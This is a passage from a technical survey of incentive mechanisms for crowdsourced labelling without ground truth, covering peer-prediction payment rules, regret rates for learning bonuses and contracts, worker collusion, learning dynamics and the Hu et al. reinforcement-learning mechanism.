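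- After t^θ tests of an arm, the error in its agreement rate is very likely below t^(−θ/2). The error in accuracy is at most 1 / [2 × (2P_L − 1)] times as large, or 2.5 times if P_L is 0.6. (Liu and Chen print a smaller constant, which doesn't affect the rate.) Over the whole project, the resulting mistakes cost about T^(1−θ/2).
- The best bonus may lie between two arms. The gap between arms is proportional to T^(−z), so if the requester's utility changes smoothly with the bonus, this costs about T^(1−z) in total.

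More tests reduce the second loss and more arms reduce the third, but both increase the first. The three losses grow at the same rate when θ = 1/2 and z = 1/4, and the regret is then of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. Over a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, or 0.03 per round.

The 2016 mechanism does better because the requester learns about every bonus from each cost report. If a worker reports a cost of one cent, the requester learns something about how the crowd would respond to five cents and to eight. When two workers agree after an offer of five cents, the requester learns only about five cents, so it has to repeat the tests for each bonus. Bandit methods can usually save tests by dropping options that look bad early, but then workers' answers would affect which bonuses the requester tries next. The fixed schedule avoids this. Liu and Chen didn't prove that T^(3/4) is the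 best possible rate for a mechanism that uses only labels, so another design might improve on it.

### What the collusion result covers

Liu and Chen also consider workers who collude to mislead the requester. In their example, workers make an effort only if the bonus exceeds what they need by some fixed amount, so that the requester learns to pay too much. They prove that this agreement is not an equilibrium. If everyone else withholds effort and is right, say, 60% of the time, a worker who makes an effort matches the others more often, and that worker's data doesn't affect their own future bonus. Each worker therefore does better by breaking the agreement on tasks where effort costs little.

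With the numbers above and a bonus of ten cents, a worker profits from breaking the agreement when effort costs less than 0.6 cents, which is true of 30% of tasks. But the workers can still gain as a group. Suppose half the true answers are "yes". Honest workers make an effort on every task at a bonus level of 8.33 cents, and each earns 2.67 cents per task on average and spends one cent's worth of effort. If all the workers guess whenever the bonus level is below 12 cents, the requester finds that lower levels don't work and pays 12 cents, which is still worthwhile for it. Each worker then earns 3.84 cents for the same effort, so everyone who keeps the agreement gains 1.17 cents per task.

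The proof therefore shows that such an agreement is unstable if workers can't enforce it. Workers who know each other and meet on the same platform for months might be able to enforce it, for example by excluding anyone who breaks it from their forum. The two-group design doesn't prevent this, because each group can raise the other's pay. The proof also assumes that workers who make no effort still do better than a coin toss. If colluders guess at random, nobody gains by being the only one to try, unless some workers stay out of the agreement.

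### The assumptions behind both mechanisms

Both mechanisms handle only questions with two possible answers. With three or more, two workers can both be wrong and still disagree, so the probability that they agree is no longer p² + (1 − p)². Both mechanisms also assume that each worker is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, so they don't cover a worker who spots offensive images well but wrongly flags many harmless ones.

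In the basic model, all workers have the same accuracy with effort and the same accuracy without it. Liu and Chen relax this in the 2017 paper for a large crowd in which no single worker noticeably affects the average. The requester first estimates the average accuracy p̄ from overall agreement, and then a worker's own accuracy from how often that worker agrees with the others:

worker's accuracy = (worker's agreement rate + p̄ − 1) / (2p̄ − 1)

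If the average accuracy is 0.8 and a worker agrees with the others 56% of the time, that worker's accuracy is 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6. The regret still grows like T^(3/4). Workers needn't be rational in this version either, as long as each worker's accuracy depends on the bonus in a stable way. But this assumption also rules out workers trying to mislead the requester.

Workers' accuracy without effort must be above one half, and in the 2017 paper the requester must also know a lower limit for it. Liu and Chen called this assumption "somewhat bothering" and hoped to find a proof that avoids it. It is hardest to defend for difficult tasks, where a worker who makes no effort may do no better than guessing.

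The model draws effort costs anew for each task from a fixed distribution, so no worker has consistently high costs, gets tired, or improves with practice. Workers know the cost distribution and both accuracy levels, so they start with information that the requester lacks. Liu and Chen also assume that workers settle on the equilibrium that pays them the most.

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) drops the limits on skill and on the number of labels. The requester starts without knowing how accurate each worker is and learns from the reports how workers' observations relate to one another. A badly chosen payment can make workers lie, which corrupts the data used to set later payments. The requester therefore chooses payments that make honesty the best strategy under every relationship still consistent with the data. These payments are expensive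 at first and become cheaper as the requester learns more.

With N workers, the regret grows like N√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the paper proves that no method can achieve a better rate in this setting. But two assumptions make the requester's task easier. Every observation takes the same fixed amount of effort from a worker, so the requester never has to decide how much effort to pay for. Workers also care only about their pay in the current round, so nobody does poor work now to earn more later.

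### When the requester can see the outcome

Researchers have studied the learning problem in more depth for requesters who can judge the finished work. In economics, a contract is a rule that sets a payment for each possible outcome. In *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets*, Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan (2014) consider a requester who posts a contract, sees the quality of a randomly chosen worker's work, and then adjusts the contract for the next worker. If checking quality is as hard as doing the task, they suggest basing pay on gold questions.

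Their algorithm begins with one region that contains every possible contract, and tests only the least and most generous contracts in it. Suppose the least generous contract brings in work worth 40 cents for a payment of 5 cents, and the most generous brings in work worth 50 cents for 12 cents. Every contract in between produces work worth 40 to 50 cents and costs 5 to 12 cents, so the requester's profit is between 28 and 45 cents. The algorithm repeatedly picks the region with the highest possible profit, given the data so far. When it has enough data on a region, it splits that region into smaller ones. As a result, it spends most of its tests on promising contracts.

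The regret grows like T^((d+1)/(d+2)), up to a logarithmic factor, where d measures how many nearly optimal regions the algorithm has to search. This is √T for d = 0, T^(2/3) for d = 1, and T^(3/4) for d = 2. The proof holds even if workers aren't rational, as long as work of at least a given quality becomes more common when the requester pays more for reaching that quality.

Finding the best contract gets much harder as the number of outcomes grows. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes results by Banghua Zhu and colleagues for workers whose costs and abilities the requester doesn't know. If the contract can set any payment for each of m outcomes, the best method's regret over T rounds lies between T^(1−1/(m+2)) and T^(1−1/(2m+1)). With ten outcomes, the average loss per round could be about 0.3 after a million rounds.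 The result depends on workers having a very large number of possible actions. If the requester pays a fixed share of the value of the work instead, the best possible regret rate is T^(2/3).

Dütting and colleagues explain the difference by the cost of a small mistake. If the best share is 20% and the requester pays 21%, it loses at most about one hundredth of the value of the work, but if it pays 19%, workers may stop trying. A requester who pays a fixed share therefore always knows that it is safer to pay slightly too much. When each outcome has its own payment, the safe direction in which to adjust the payments varies from contract to contract, and the requester has to search for it.

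Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, study a case closer to Liu and Chen's, in which a worker either makes an effort or doesn't. The requester knows how likely each outcome is with and without effort, but not what effort costs. The contract affects the worker's decision only through how much more the worker expects to earn by making the effort. As in Liu and Chen's equation, this difference sets a cut-off, and workers whose costs are below it make the effort. The requester can therefore search for the best cut-off, however many outcomes there are. The regret grows like T^(2/3) even if the costs arrive in the worst possible order, and no method can achieve a better rate.

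If every worker has the same unknown cost, the rate improves to about √T. The requester offers a contract that pays just enough for a cost in the middle of the possible range, and watches the outcomes until it can tell whether workers are trying. It then discards half of the range and repeats. With costs between zero and two cents, seven repetitions narrow the range to less than 0.02 cents. The requester then adds a little to the payment, because workers would stop trying if it were even slightly too low.

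The table leaves out constants and logarithms and measures losses on a scale where a round is worth at most 1 to the requester.

| Setting | What the requester sees | Growth of regret | Average loss per round after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Chen, 2016 | Labels and reported costs | T^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| Liu and Chen, 2017 | Labels | T^(3/4) | 0.03 |
| Fixed share of the value | Outcomes | T^(2/3) | 0.01 |
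| Any payments for three outcomes | Outcomes | Between T^(4/5) and T^(6/7) | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Effort or no effort, varying costs | Outcomes | T^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| Effort or no effort, one fixed cost | Outcomes | T^(1/2) | 0.001 |

Judging by these rates alone, a requester who sees only labels does only slightly worse than one who sees outcomes. But Liu and Chen's rates depend on workers reaching a particular equilibrium, while the rates for outcomes do not. Poiani and colleagues mention that a platform could use signals of quality, such as agreement with other workers, as outcomes. However, their proof requires the chance of each outcome to depend only on the worker's own effort, and the chance of agreeing with a peer also depends on the peer's effort.

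The proofs for observed outcomes also avoid the problem that the two groups address. Ho and colleagues assume that a new worker arrives in each round, so no worker stays to benefit from misleading the requester. In the case with one fixed cost, the requester could face the same worker in every round. That worker could refuse the first few offers to appear to have a high cost, then collect a higher payment for the rest of the project. The proof rules this out by assuming that the worker always takes the best option in the current round.

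## Analysis and simulation of workers who learn from their pay

An equilibrium proof shows that honest workers have no reason to change, but it doesn't show how a crowd becomes honest. New workers rarely know the best strategy, so they try something, see what it earns and adjust, while the other workers do the same. Researchers have studied this process with mathematical models and simulations, mostly under a fixed payment rule.

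### The multiplicative-weights update

Suppose that on each yes-or-no task a worker chooses between four options: report what they saw, report the opposite, say "yes", or say "no". Under the multiplicative-weights update, a common model of learning, each option has a weight, which starts at 1. The worker picks an option with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round,

new weight = old weight × exp(β × r)

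where r is the score that the option would have earned in that round, and β sets how strongly the worker reacts. After many rounds, the probability of choosing option i is

exp(β × Rᵢ) / [exp(β × R₁) + exp(β × R₂) + exp(β × R₃) + exp(β × R₄)]

where each R is the option's total score so far.

In a simple version of the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, which for two labels is the same as correlated agreement, a worker gains a point for matching the peer's answer on the current task and loses a point for matching the peer's answer on the previous one. With β = 0.69, gaining a point doubles a weight and losing one halves it. The peer's answer before the first round counts as "no". Suppose the peer then answers "yes", "no" and "yes", and in each round the worker sees the same label that the peer reports.

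| Option | Scores in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Weight after each round | Chance of choosing it in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 4, 8 | 75% |
| Report the opposite | −1, −1, −1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1% |
| Always say "yes" | 1, −1, 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 19% |
| Always say "no" | −1, 1, −1 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 5% |

One mistake can undo much of this. If the worker had seen "no" in round 3, honesty would have lost a point, and honesty and "always yes" would each have a 40% chance in round 4. Over more rounds, though, constant answers can't build a lead. "Always yes" gains a point when the peer switches from "no" to "yes" and loses it when the peer switches back, so its total stays between −1 and 1. With balanced labels and accuracies of 0.8, honesty gains an average of 0.18 points per round, as long as the peer is honest too.

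### Learners without regret who never become honest

Theorists often assume only that learners have no regret. A worker's regret is the difference between what the best single option would have earned over the whole period and what the worker earned. A worker has no regret if this difference, averaged over the rounds, shrinks to zero.

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, proved that this isn't enough. For any rule that bases payments on a fixed number of recent answers, some pair of no-regret learners never settles on honesty. Under the rule above, two workers who answer by coin toss are such a pair. All four options earn zero on average against a peer who answers at random, so neither worker could have done noticeably better by sticking to one of them.

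The general proof uses a more sophisticated pair of workers, who divide the project into blocks of rounds, each block one round longer than the last, and decide all their answers for a block before it starts. They learn from their pay which option to use, but apply it to invented signals instead of looking at the tasks. Neither worker would have earned more on average by using real signals, because the other's answers are also unrelated to the tasks.

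### Learners who do settle on honesty

Feng and colleagues then looked at a narrower family of learners, who choose in each round by applying a fixed formula to the four total scores alone. The formula must treat all options alike, never give a higher-scoring option a lower probability, and give an option a probability close to 1 once its lead is large enough. The family includes multiplicative weights with a fixed β, "follow the leader", which always picks the option with the highest total, and a version of "follow the leader" that first adds random noise to the totals.

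They proved that two such workers, paid by correlated agreement on yes-or-no tasks, eventually either both always report honestly or both always reverse their answers. The proof has four steps.

1. The totals for honesty and reversal always add up to zero, and the totals for constant answers stay between −1 and 1. Whichever of honesty and reversal is ahead therefore has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, so constant answers can never take over completely.
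2. If one worker is mostly honest and the other mostly reverses, both lose points on average. Their leads shrink until at least one of them starts to waver.
3. From there, a lucky run of signals and choices can give both workers a large lead for the same option. The chance of such a run within a certain number of rounds never falls below some fixed positive level, so it happens sooner or later.
4. Once both have a large lead for honesty, each earns points by being honest, which makes both more likely to be honest again. With a large enough lead, bad luck is very unlikely to reverse this. The same is true of reversal.

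Sergey Alexeev found a problem with the version published in 2022, and a revision adds the condition that the chance of choosing anything but the leading option must fall quickly enough as the lead grows. If it fell only in proportion to one over the lead, workers would never stop occasionally trying other options. The multiplicative-weights and follow-the-leader learning rules both meet the condition.

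The theorem doesn't cover rare labels because it requires each kind of agreement between the workers to be more common than each kind of disagreement. If one image in ten is offensive and workers are 80% accurate, both workers flag 10% of images, while the first alone flags 16%.

It also gives no useful estimate of how long convergence takes. With balanced labels and accuracies of 0.8, the constants in step 3 give a lower bound of less than one in 10^22,000 on the chance of the lucky run in each stretch of about 11,000 rounds. The real chance is surely far higher, but only simulations can indicate how much higher.

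The paper's simulations provide little evidence about how fast workers become honest. They ran several kinds of learner for 800 rounds, 400 times each, and measured how soon both workers settled on the same choice. Less random exploration sometimes made workers settle sooner, but the choice they settled on could be to give the same answer every time, so the measure doesn't show that they became honest. The revision also reports that the code drew signals from the wrong distribution. Both workers saw "no" 40% of the time, and the other three combinations each occurred 20% of the time, which violates the theorem's condition.

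### How many workers have to start out honest

An earlier study, by Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, followed a large population instead of two workers. Replicator dynamics began as a model of evolution. Each strategy has a share of the population, and strategies that pay better than average spread:

growth of a strategy's share = share × (its pay − the population's average pay)

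This is what multiplicative weights becomes when the steps are very small.

For example, suppose a crowd is paid by output agreement and the two labels are equally common. Honest workers, who are correct with probability 0.8 on either label, make up 60% of the crowd, and the other 40% always say "yes". An honest worker matches a random peer with probability 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.61, and a worker who always says "yes" does so with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. Saying "yes" therefore spreads, even though most workers started out honest. Honesty spreads only if more than 73.5% of the crowd is honest. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, honest workers in the same crowd earn 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.11 points on average and those who always say "yes" earn nothing, so honesty spreads from any starting share above zero.

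The 2016 study compares payment rules by the size of honesty's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to honesty. With two labels, the basin was small for output agreement and for the scoring rule of Miller and colleagues. A later rule by Jurca and Faltings pays nothing when all the workers on a task give the same answer, so always answering "yes" is no longer an equilibrium. In the simulations, workers still drifted to a mixture in which almost everybody gave the same answer. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule led to honesty from every starting mixture of honest workers and workers who give every task the same answer.

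The logarithmic peer truth serum compares how common a label is among workers on the same task with how common it is overall. It did equally well with an unlimited number of workers per task. With 16 per task, workers could still end up giving the same answer to every task if enough of them started that way.

Having more than two labels gives workers more ways to misreport. One simulation used three labels, two of them similar, like ape and monkey. When workers chose between honesty and merging neighbouring labels, paying for exact matches beyond chance led the crowd to merge the similar pair from almost every starting point. Correlated agreement led the crowd to honesty, but merging the pair pays exactly as much as honesty under that rule, so the researchers broke the tie by subtracting a tiny amount from the payoff of every strategy in which workers look at the task and then misreport.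 They argue that workers who have already looked would find it simpler to be honest.

To simulate more realistic conditions, they fitted a model to each of the 104 online-course questions used in the proofs on more than two labels. For each question, they started the crowd from 100 random mixtures of strategies and counted how many ended in honesty. Questions with three possible grades had eight strategies, including always giving the same grade, grading one step too high and merging neighbouring grades. On average, an eighth of the crowd therefore started out honest.

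Correlated agreement and the peer truth serum with unlimited workers most consistently had large basins. Results for exact matches beyond chance varied widely between questions, and output agreement and Miller and colleagues' rule did poorly. With three workers per task, which is typical for peer grading, the peer truth serum did worse than with unlimited workers, even though the researchers tested it against fewer strategies.

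Output agreement looks even worse if workers can gradually shift the threshold at which they answer "high". In the bell-curve model of Frongillo and colleagues, the threshold drifts away from 0 unless it starts exactly there, so the basin is a single point.

### Effort, shared cues and real people

Both studies of learning workers leave out the effort of looking at a task, and including it changes the results for the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. If that effort costs a worker two cents per task and the bonus level is 20 cents, an honest worker earns 3.6 cents per task from an honest peer and nothing from a peer who always answers "yes". In the replicator model, honesty then spreads only if more than 56% of the crowd starts out honest. Doubling the bonus level lowers this threshold to 28%.

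The first step of Feng and colleagues' proof also fails. Honesty and reversal both require looking at the task, so if pay per point is too low or peers are careless, the totals for both can keep falling while those for the constant answers stay near zero. Two workers who start out careless may then never discover that they would both be better off if they both tried. A worker who hasn't looked at a task also can't know what an honest answer would have earned, and so can't calculate the weights in the example above.

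The results depend as much on which strategies are included. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, workers who all follow a cue such as the dark corner earn 0.5 points from one another. If some of the crowd does this, honesty spreads only if more than 73.5% of workers are honest, even when effort is ignored. The same threshold applies under output agreement with workers who always say "yes". Neither study includes a shared-cue strategy, so large basins don't show that a rule resists shared cues.

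Some evidence suggests that people learn in this way. Ido Erev and Alvin Roth showed in 1998 that simple learning models reproduce important features of how people play economic games. A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), describes an experiment in which paid workers who played a peer-prediction game repeatedly soon coordinated on false but better-paid reports, much as the simulations predict. But simulated workers can't talk to each other, leave for another job or invent a strategy that the programmer didn't list. The simulations are therefore most convincing as evidence against a rule. If even simple learners drift away from honesty, a requester has a reason to avoid the rule, but a rule that keeps simulated workers honest may still fail with people.

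These models of learning apply more directly when the workers are computer programs. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), language models earn rewards from a determinant-based rule like Kong's and update their strategies by a known method. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the language models have no regret in the long run and their final strategies converge to a truthful equilibrium.

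### When the requester is learning too

Workers who learn from past pay may not respond to the current bonus, which can mislead a requester who is still searching for the right one. Suppose effort costs a worker two cents per task, peers are careful, and the worker chooses between effort and constant answers by comparing their total earnings so far, net of that cost. At a bonus level of 20 cents, effort earns 1.6 cents more per task than constant answers, so it leads by $16 after 1,000 tasks. If the requester then tests a bonus level of five cents, effort earns 1.1 cents less per task than constant answers, but its total stays ahead for about another 1,450 tasks. During this time, the requester sees accurate labels and may conclude that five cents is enough.

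Liu and Chen's methods for learning the bonus assume that workers respond to each new offer immediately. If workers respond to an average of past offers instead, short tests will produce similar accuracy at every bonus level. The requester could hold each bonus for longer, but this would slow the search. The problem disappears if workers keep track of points instead of money and multiply them by the current bonus.

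A payer who understands the delay can exploit it. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies "mean-based" learners, who rarely choose an option whose total past payoff is clearly below that of the best option. A worker who uses multiplicative weights, with β suitably adjusted to the length of the project, is one such learner. In the paper's example, a project is worth 1 if it succeeds, and a worker has three options.

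| Option | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Medium effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High effort | 1/2 | 1 |

With a fixed contract, the payer can keep at most 1/3 per round. The payer does better by paying slightly more than 2/3 for each success during the first half of the rounds and nothing afterwards. The worker chooses high effort while the payments last. When they stop, medium effort has almost the same total payoff as high effort and loses less per round, so the worker switches to medium effort and continues until the end. The payer averages 5/12 per round, and the worker ends up with roughly nothing.

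Guruganesh and colleagues proved that, when the only outcomes are success and failure, no sequence of contracts beats this pattern against such a learner. However, the payer has to know when the relationship will end, and the pattern's advantage shrinks as the end date becomes less certain. The payer also has to observe success, which a requester without ground truth can't do. The paper leaves open the case of several learners at once.

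Workers can protect themselves by meeting a more demanding learning standard called no swap regret. A worker meets it if, for each option, they would not have earned noticeably more by switching to another option every time they chose it. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, proved that a payer gains almost nothing by varying its offers against such a worker. They also proved that a payer that keeps one fixed strategy against any no-regret learner does nearly as well as it would against a worker who always responds perfectly.

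Ignoring constants, the payer's shortfall per round can be as large as the square root of the worker's average regret, so an average regret of 0.01 could mean a shortfall of about 0.1. This is because a worker with little regret may still occasionally make a choice that is only slightly worse for them but much worse for the payer. These results assume the worker has no private information, but a labeller privately knows both the signal and the effort cost.

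In *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, Liu and Ratliff (2024) study a payer and a worker who both learn. The worker picks the option whose average past reward plus the payer's offer is highest. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the payer's regret grows like √T over T rounds, or like T^(2/3) if the worker sometimes experiments. The payer can achieve these rates because it sees which option the worker chose and ties the payment to that option. A requester buying labels can't see whether a worker made an effort, so the rates don't carry over to labelling.

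## Reinforcement learning tested on simulated workers

Liu and Chen's methods for finding the right bonus work only if workers respond to each offer as the equilibrium predicts. Hu and colleagues designed their 2018 mechanism to also handle workers who respond slowly or make mistakes. It uses reinforcement learning to adjust the bonus each round and to learn from the labels how the crowd responds. Most peer-prediction rules compare a worker with only one or a few peers, so most of the labels the requester has bought don't affect the score. Hu and colleagues instead estimate the true labels from all the workers' answers and score each worker against those estimates.

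The paper supports the mechanism with two theorems about rational workers and simulations of three kinds of artificial worker. A preprint, which lists four authors instead of five, has the same results table and also contains the proofs and the details of the simulated workers.

### One round of the mechanism

Each round has five steps.

1. The requester announces a bonus level and hands out a batch of yes-or-no tasks.
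2. The workers decide how much effort to make and submit their labels.
3. An inference algorithm estimates the true labels, each worker's accuracy, and the share of tasks that the requester has now labelled correctly.
4. The requester pays for each label a base amount plus bonus level × (score − 1/2). The score is the probability, according to the algorithm, that the label is correct.
5. The learning algorithm records the requester's estimated utility for the round and chooses the next bonus level from a short list.

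At a bonus level of 10 cents, a label that is 90% likely to be correct adds 4 cents to the base amount, and one that is 20% likely to be correct subtracts 3 cents. If these probability estimates are good, a worker's average pay is close to what a requester who could see accuracy directly would offer.

### Sampling the true labels

The inference algorithm uses Gibbs sampling, which explores the many possible combinations of labels by changing one label at a time. It first guesses every true label at random. Then it goes through the tasks in order, calculating the probability that each one is a "yes", assuming its current labels for the other tasks are correct, and drawing a new label with that probability. Each pass through all the tasks produces one sample. Hu and colleagues draw 1,000 samples and discard the early ones, which still depend on the random start. A worker's score for a label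 is the share of the remaining samples that agree with it.

To calculate the probability for one task, the algorithm counts how often each worker has agreed with the current labels on the other tasks. With the settings in the preprint's proofs, the odds of "yes" start at

(other tasks labelled "yes" + 1) / (other tasks labelled "no" + 1)

and each worker who answered "yes" multiplies them by

(agreements + 2) / (disagreements + 1)

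while each worker who answered "no" divides them by the same quantity. The added numbers come from Dirichlet priors, which are starting beliefs about unknown proportions and work like a few imaginary observations. These priors assume that workers are somewhat more likely to be right than wrong.

Suppose one worker has agreed with the current labels on 89 of the other 99 tasks, and two others have agreed on 59 each. The first worker says "yes" and the other two say "no". If "yes" and "no" are about equally common, the odds of "yes" are 8.3 × 1.02 / (1.49 × 1.49), or about 3.8, which is a probability of 79%. EM gives 80% for nearly the same case. EM estimates one accuracy for each worker and treats it as exact, while the sampler averages over many plausible sets of labels.

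A reviewer asked how much computing this takes. The published version adds a theorem, not in the preprint, that the running time grows in proportion to samples × tasks × workers. With 1,000 samples, 100 tasks and ten workers, each round takes about a million steps, which is trivial for a computer.

### Why inflated accuracy would mislead the learner

The estimated share of correct labels determines part of the learner's reward. In the simulations, the requester's utility for a round is

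(share of labels correct)¹⁰ − 0.001 × total pay

Hu and colleagues tested the inference step on workers' judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, mixed with random labels. When many labels were random, EM and a related method, variational inference, overestimated the share of correct labels by as much as 0.45, while the sampler's error was much smaller.

An error of this size would ruin the learning. If ten workers guess, about half their labels are right, and the labels are worth 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. An estimated accuracy of 0.95 makes them look worth 0.60. By the formula above, ten careful workers at a bonus level of 1 bring the requester about 0.59 per round. A learner that relied on EM could therefore rate guessers on the lowest pay about as highly as careful workers paid ten times as much.

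The test used one dataset. A reviewer was surprised that the sampler clearly beat variational inference even without added noise, because other studies have found variational inference reliable. The reviewer suggested trying more datasets. Random labels are also the easiest bad labels to handle, because guessers agree with each other no more often than they would by chance.

### Choosing the next bonus level

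The learner's state consists of the crowd's estimated average accuracy and the bonus level from the previous round. The learner can't use the current round's accuracy because it has to set the bonus before the workers respond.

For every past round, the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed, counting later ones for less. With a discount factor of 0.5, rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.15 = 1.45. It then uses Gaussian-process regression to predict the total for any state and bonus level from past rounds, giving more weight to the most similar ones. A round with an accuracy of 0.80 and a bonus level of 1 therefore helps predict the total for one with an accuracy of 0.82 and the same bonus level. The algorithm chooses the bonus level with the highest predicted total 80% of the time and a random level the other 20%, to keep testing the alternatives.

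### The theorem about a single round

Hu and colleagues proved that, within one round, honest effort pays a worker best if all the others are honest and make an effort too. The theorem has three conditions. There must be many tasks. The bonus level must be above c / (q − 1/2) for every worker, where c is the worker's effort cost and q is their accuracy with effort. And the crowd must be good enough for the inference to work, which means that

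(2q₁)² × (2q₂)² × … × (2q_N)² ≥ number of tasks

The left side is about 127,000 for ten workers with an accuracy of 0.9, far more than the 100 tasks in the simulations. It is only 38 for ten workers with an accuracy of 0.6, and 34 for three workers with an accuracy of 0.9.

The proof assumes that the inference works, so that a worker's estimated accuracy is close to their true accuracy. Pay then rises with true accuracy, and the worker gains from making an effort whenever the bonus makes up for that effort.

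A reviewer of Hu and colleagues' paper objected that it has a "chicken-and-egg problem". The proof that the inference works treats workers' accuracy as fixed, although workers choose it. The proof that workers choose to be accurate assumes that the inference works.

The two proofs can be combined for a single worker who considers slacking. If nine of ten workers are careful, they alone bring the left-hand side to about 39,000, so the inference is accurate whatever the tenth does, and the tenth does best by being careful. But this only shows that a careful crowd has reason to stay careful. Some of the simulated workers start by making an effort on 20% of tasks, so their accuracy is 0.58 and the left-hand side is about 19. The theorem doesn't apply to that crowd, so it can't show that the mechanism would improve it.

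*Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili et al., 2025) addresses a similar weakness in a related problem. It describes learning algorithms that encourage agents to perform well and guarantee the payer a certain total reward even if the agents are not in equilibrium. But these algorithms learn from rewards the payer observes, and a requester without ground truth has no such rewards to observe.

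The same reviewer asked whether the requester must know the workers' costs in advance. The theorem holds only if every bonus level on offer is high enough, including the ones the algorithm picks at random. A requester can ensure this only if they know an upper limit for c / (q − 1/2), and one weak worker can raise that limit a lot.

### Rare labels

The theorem also leaves out workers who give every task the same answer. Workers in the model either look at the task or toss a coin, then report the resulting label or its opposite. The omission matters when one label is much more common than the other, because the payment rule does not deduct for agreement expected by chance.

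Suppose 95% of images are harmless. If the other workers are careful, the inferred labels are mostly right, and a worker who marks everything "harmless" agrees with them 95% of the time. At a bonus level of 1, that worker earns 0.45 per label without any effort. A careful worker with an accuracy of 0.8 earns 0.30 and has to put in effort. No bonus level makes honesty the better choice here, because a higher bonus widens the gap. Even when careful workers are more accurate than the constant answer, the bonus must be higher than the theorem requires. With an accuracy of 0.9, an effort cost of 0.02 and 80% of images harmless, it must exceed 0.02 / (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.2, four times the theorem's 0.05.

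Hu and colleagues present the rule's behaviour with unbalanced labels as an advantage. In simulations of ten workers who each label 90 of 100 tasks, they compared its payments with those of the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, which, unlike theirs, subtracts chance agreement. They varied the share of "yes" answers from 5% to 95% and the other workers' accuracy from 0.6 to 0.95. A worker's average pay under their rule depended almost entirely on that worker's own strategy, whereas under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule it also depended on the balance of labels and on the other workers. With accuracies of 0.8 and 5% "yes" answers, honest workers average 0.30 points per task under their rule and 0.034 under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. Payments under their rule also varied less from one simulated batch to the next.

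Steadier pay benefits honest workers. But the comparison included only careful honest workers, careless honest workers and careful workers who reverse their answers. It left out workers who always give the common label, who would have earned the most under the newer rule at both ends of the range and nothing on average under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule.

### Can a worker push up future pay?

Liu and Chen split the crowd into two groups because workers who return each round might do poor work to raise the bonus. Hu and colleagues use all workers' labels to set one bonus level for everyone, so they need a different defence against this.

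They rely on the expense of raising the bonus. One worker can lower the estimated quality of the labels only so far, because the others' labels still determine most of the answers. A higher bonus level, however, means paying all the other workers more. If the extra pay outweighs the largest improvement that the learner could hope for, one worker's poor labels will never persuade it to raise the bonus. The theorem states this as

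η × M × G × S > [F(1) − F(1 − ψ)] / (1 − γ)

On the left, η is the weight of payments in the requester's utility, M is the number of tasks, G is the smallest gap between two bonus levels, and S is the sum of the other workers' accuracies. On the right, F is the value of the labels, ψ is the most one worker can lower the estimated share of correct labels, and γ is the discount factor. For balanced labels, ψ is twice the product of √(4q(1 − q)) over all the other workers.

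The gap G explains why the bonus levels must not be too close together. If the requester could choose between 0.10 and 0.11, a small drop in estimated quality would make the higher level look worthwhile. Hu and colleagues suggest that others who design learning algorithms for use with strategic people should also leave gaps between the available actions. But a requester with widely spaced levels will often pay more than necessary.

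With the simulation settings, nine other workers with an accuracy of 0.9 give ψ = 2 × 0.6⁹, or about 0.02. The requester values labels by the tenth power of the share correct, so even this small drop reduces their value by 0.18. The left-hand side of the condition is 0.001 × 100 × 0.9 × 8.1 = 0.73, so the condition holds only if γ is below about 0.75.

The printed condition also seems to contain a mistake. It uses the other workers' full accuracy, but the payment rule rewards only accuracy above one half. With that corrected, S falls from 8.1 to 3.6, and γ must be below about 0.43. A learner with that discount factor gives a reward three rounds away only 8% of the weight of an immediate one, so it can hardly plan ahead. Hu and colleagues don't state which discount factor they used. Reinforcement learning commonly uses values above 0.9, so the theorem may not cover their simulations.

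A larger crowd solves this problem. With 20 workers instead of ten, one worker can lower the estimated share of correct labels by only about 0.0001, and the corrected condition holds for any discount factor up to 0.998. For a crowd of any size, the theorem also assumes that the learner's predictions are close to the true values and that all the other workers are honest, so it doesn't cover two workers who mislead the learner together.

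### Three kinds of simulated worker

In the simulations, ten workers label 100 tasks per round, and an episode lasts 28 rounds. Effort costs 0.02 per task and gives an accuracy of 0.9. There is no base payment, and the bonus level can be 0.1, 1, 5 or 10. Workers differ only in how they decide whether to make an effort. None of them reverses answers, gives constant answers or colludes.

Rational workers choose whatever pays best. With these numbers, any bonus level above 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05 is enough to make them try, and the lowest available level is twice that, so they make an effort in every round whatever the requester does. Hu and colleagues did this deliberately, and explain in the preprint that the theorem makes it safe to assume that rational workers always try. The learner only has to discover that it should pay the minimum. Because it can't choose a bonus that is too low, the experiment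 doesn't test whether it can find an unknown effort cost.

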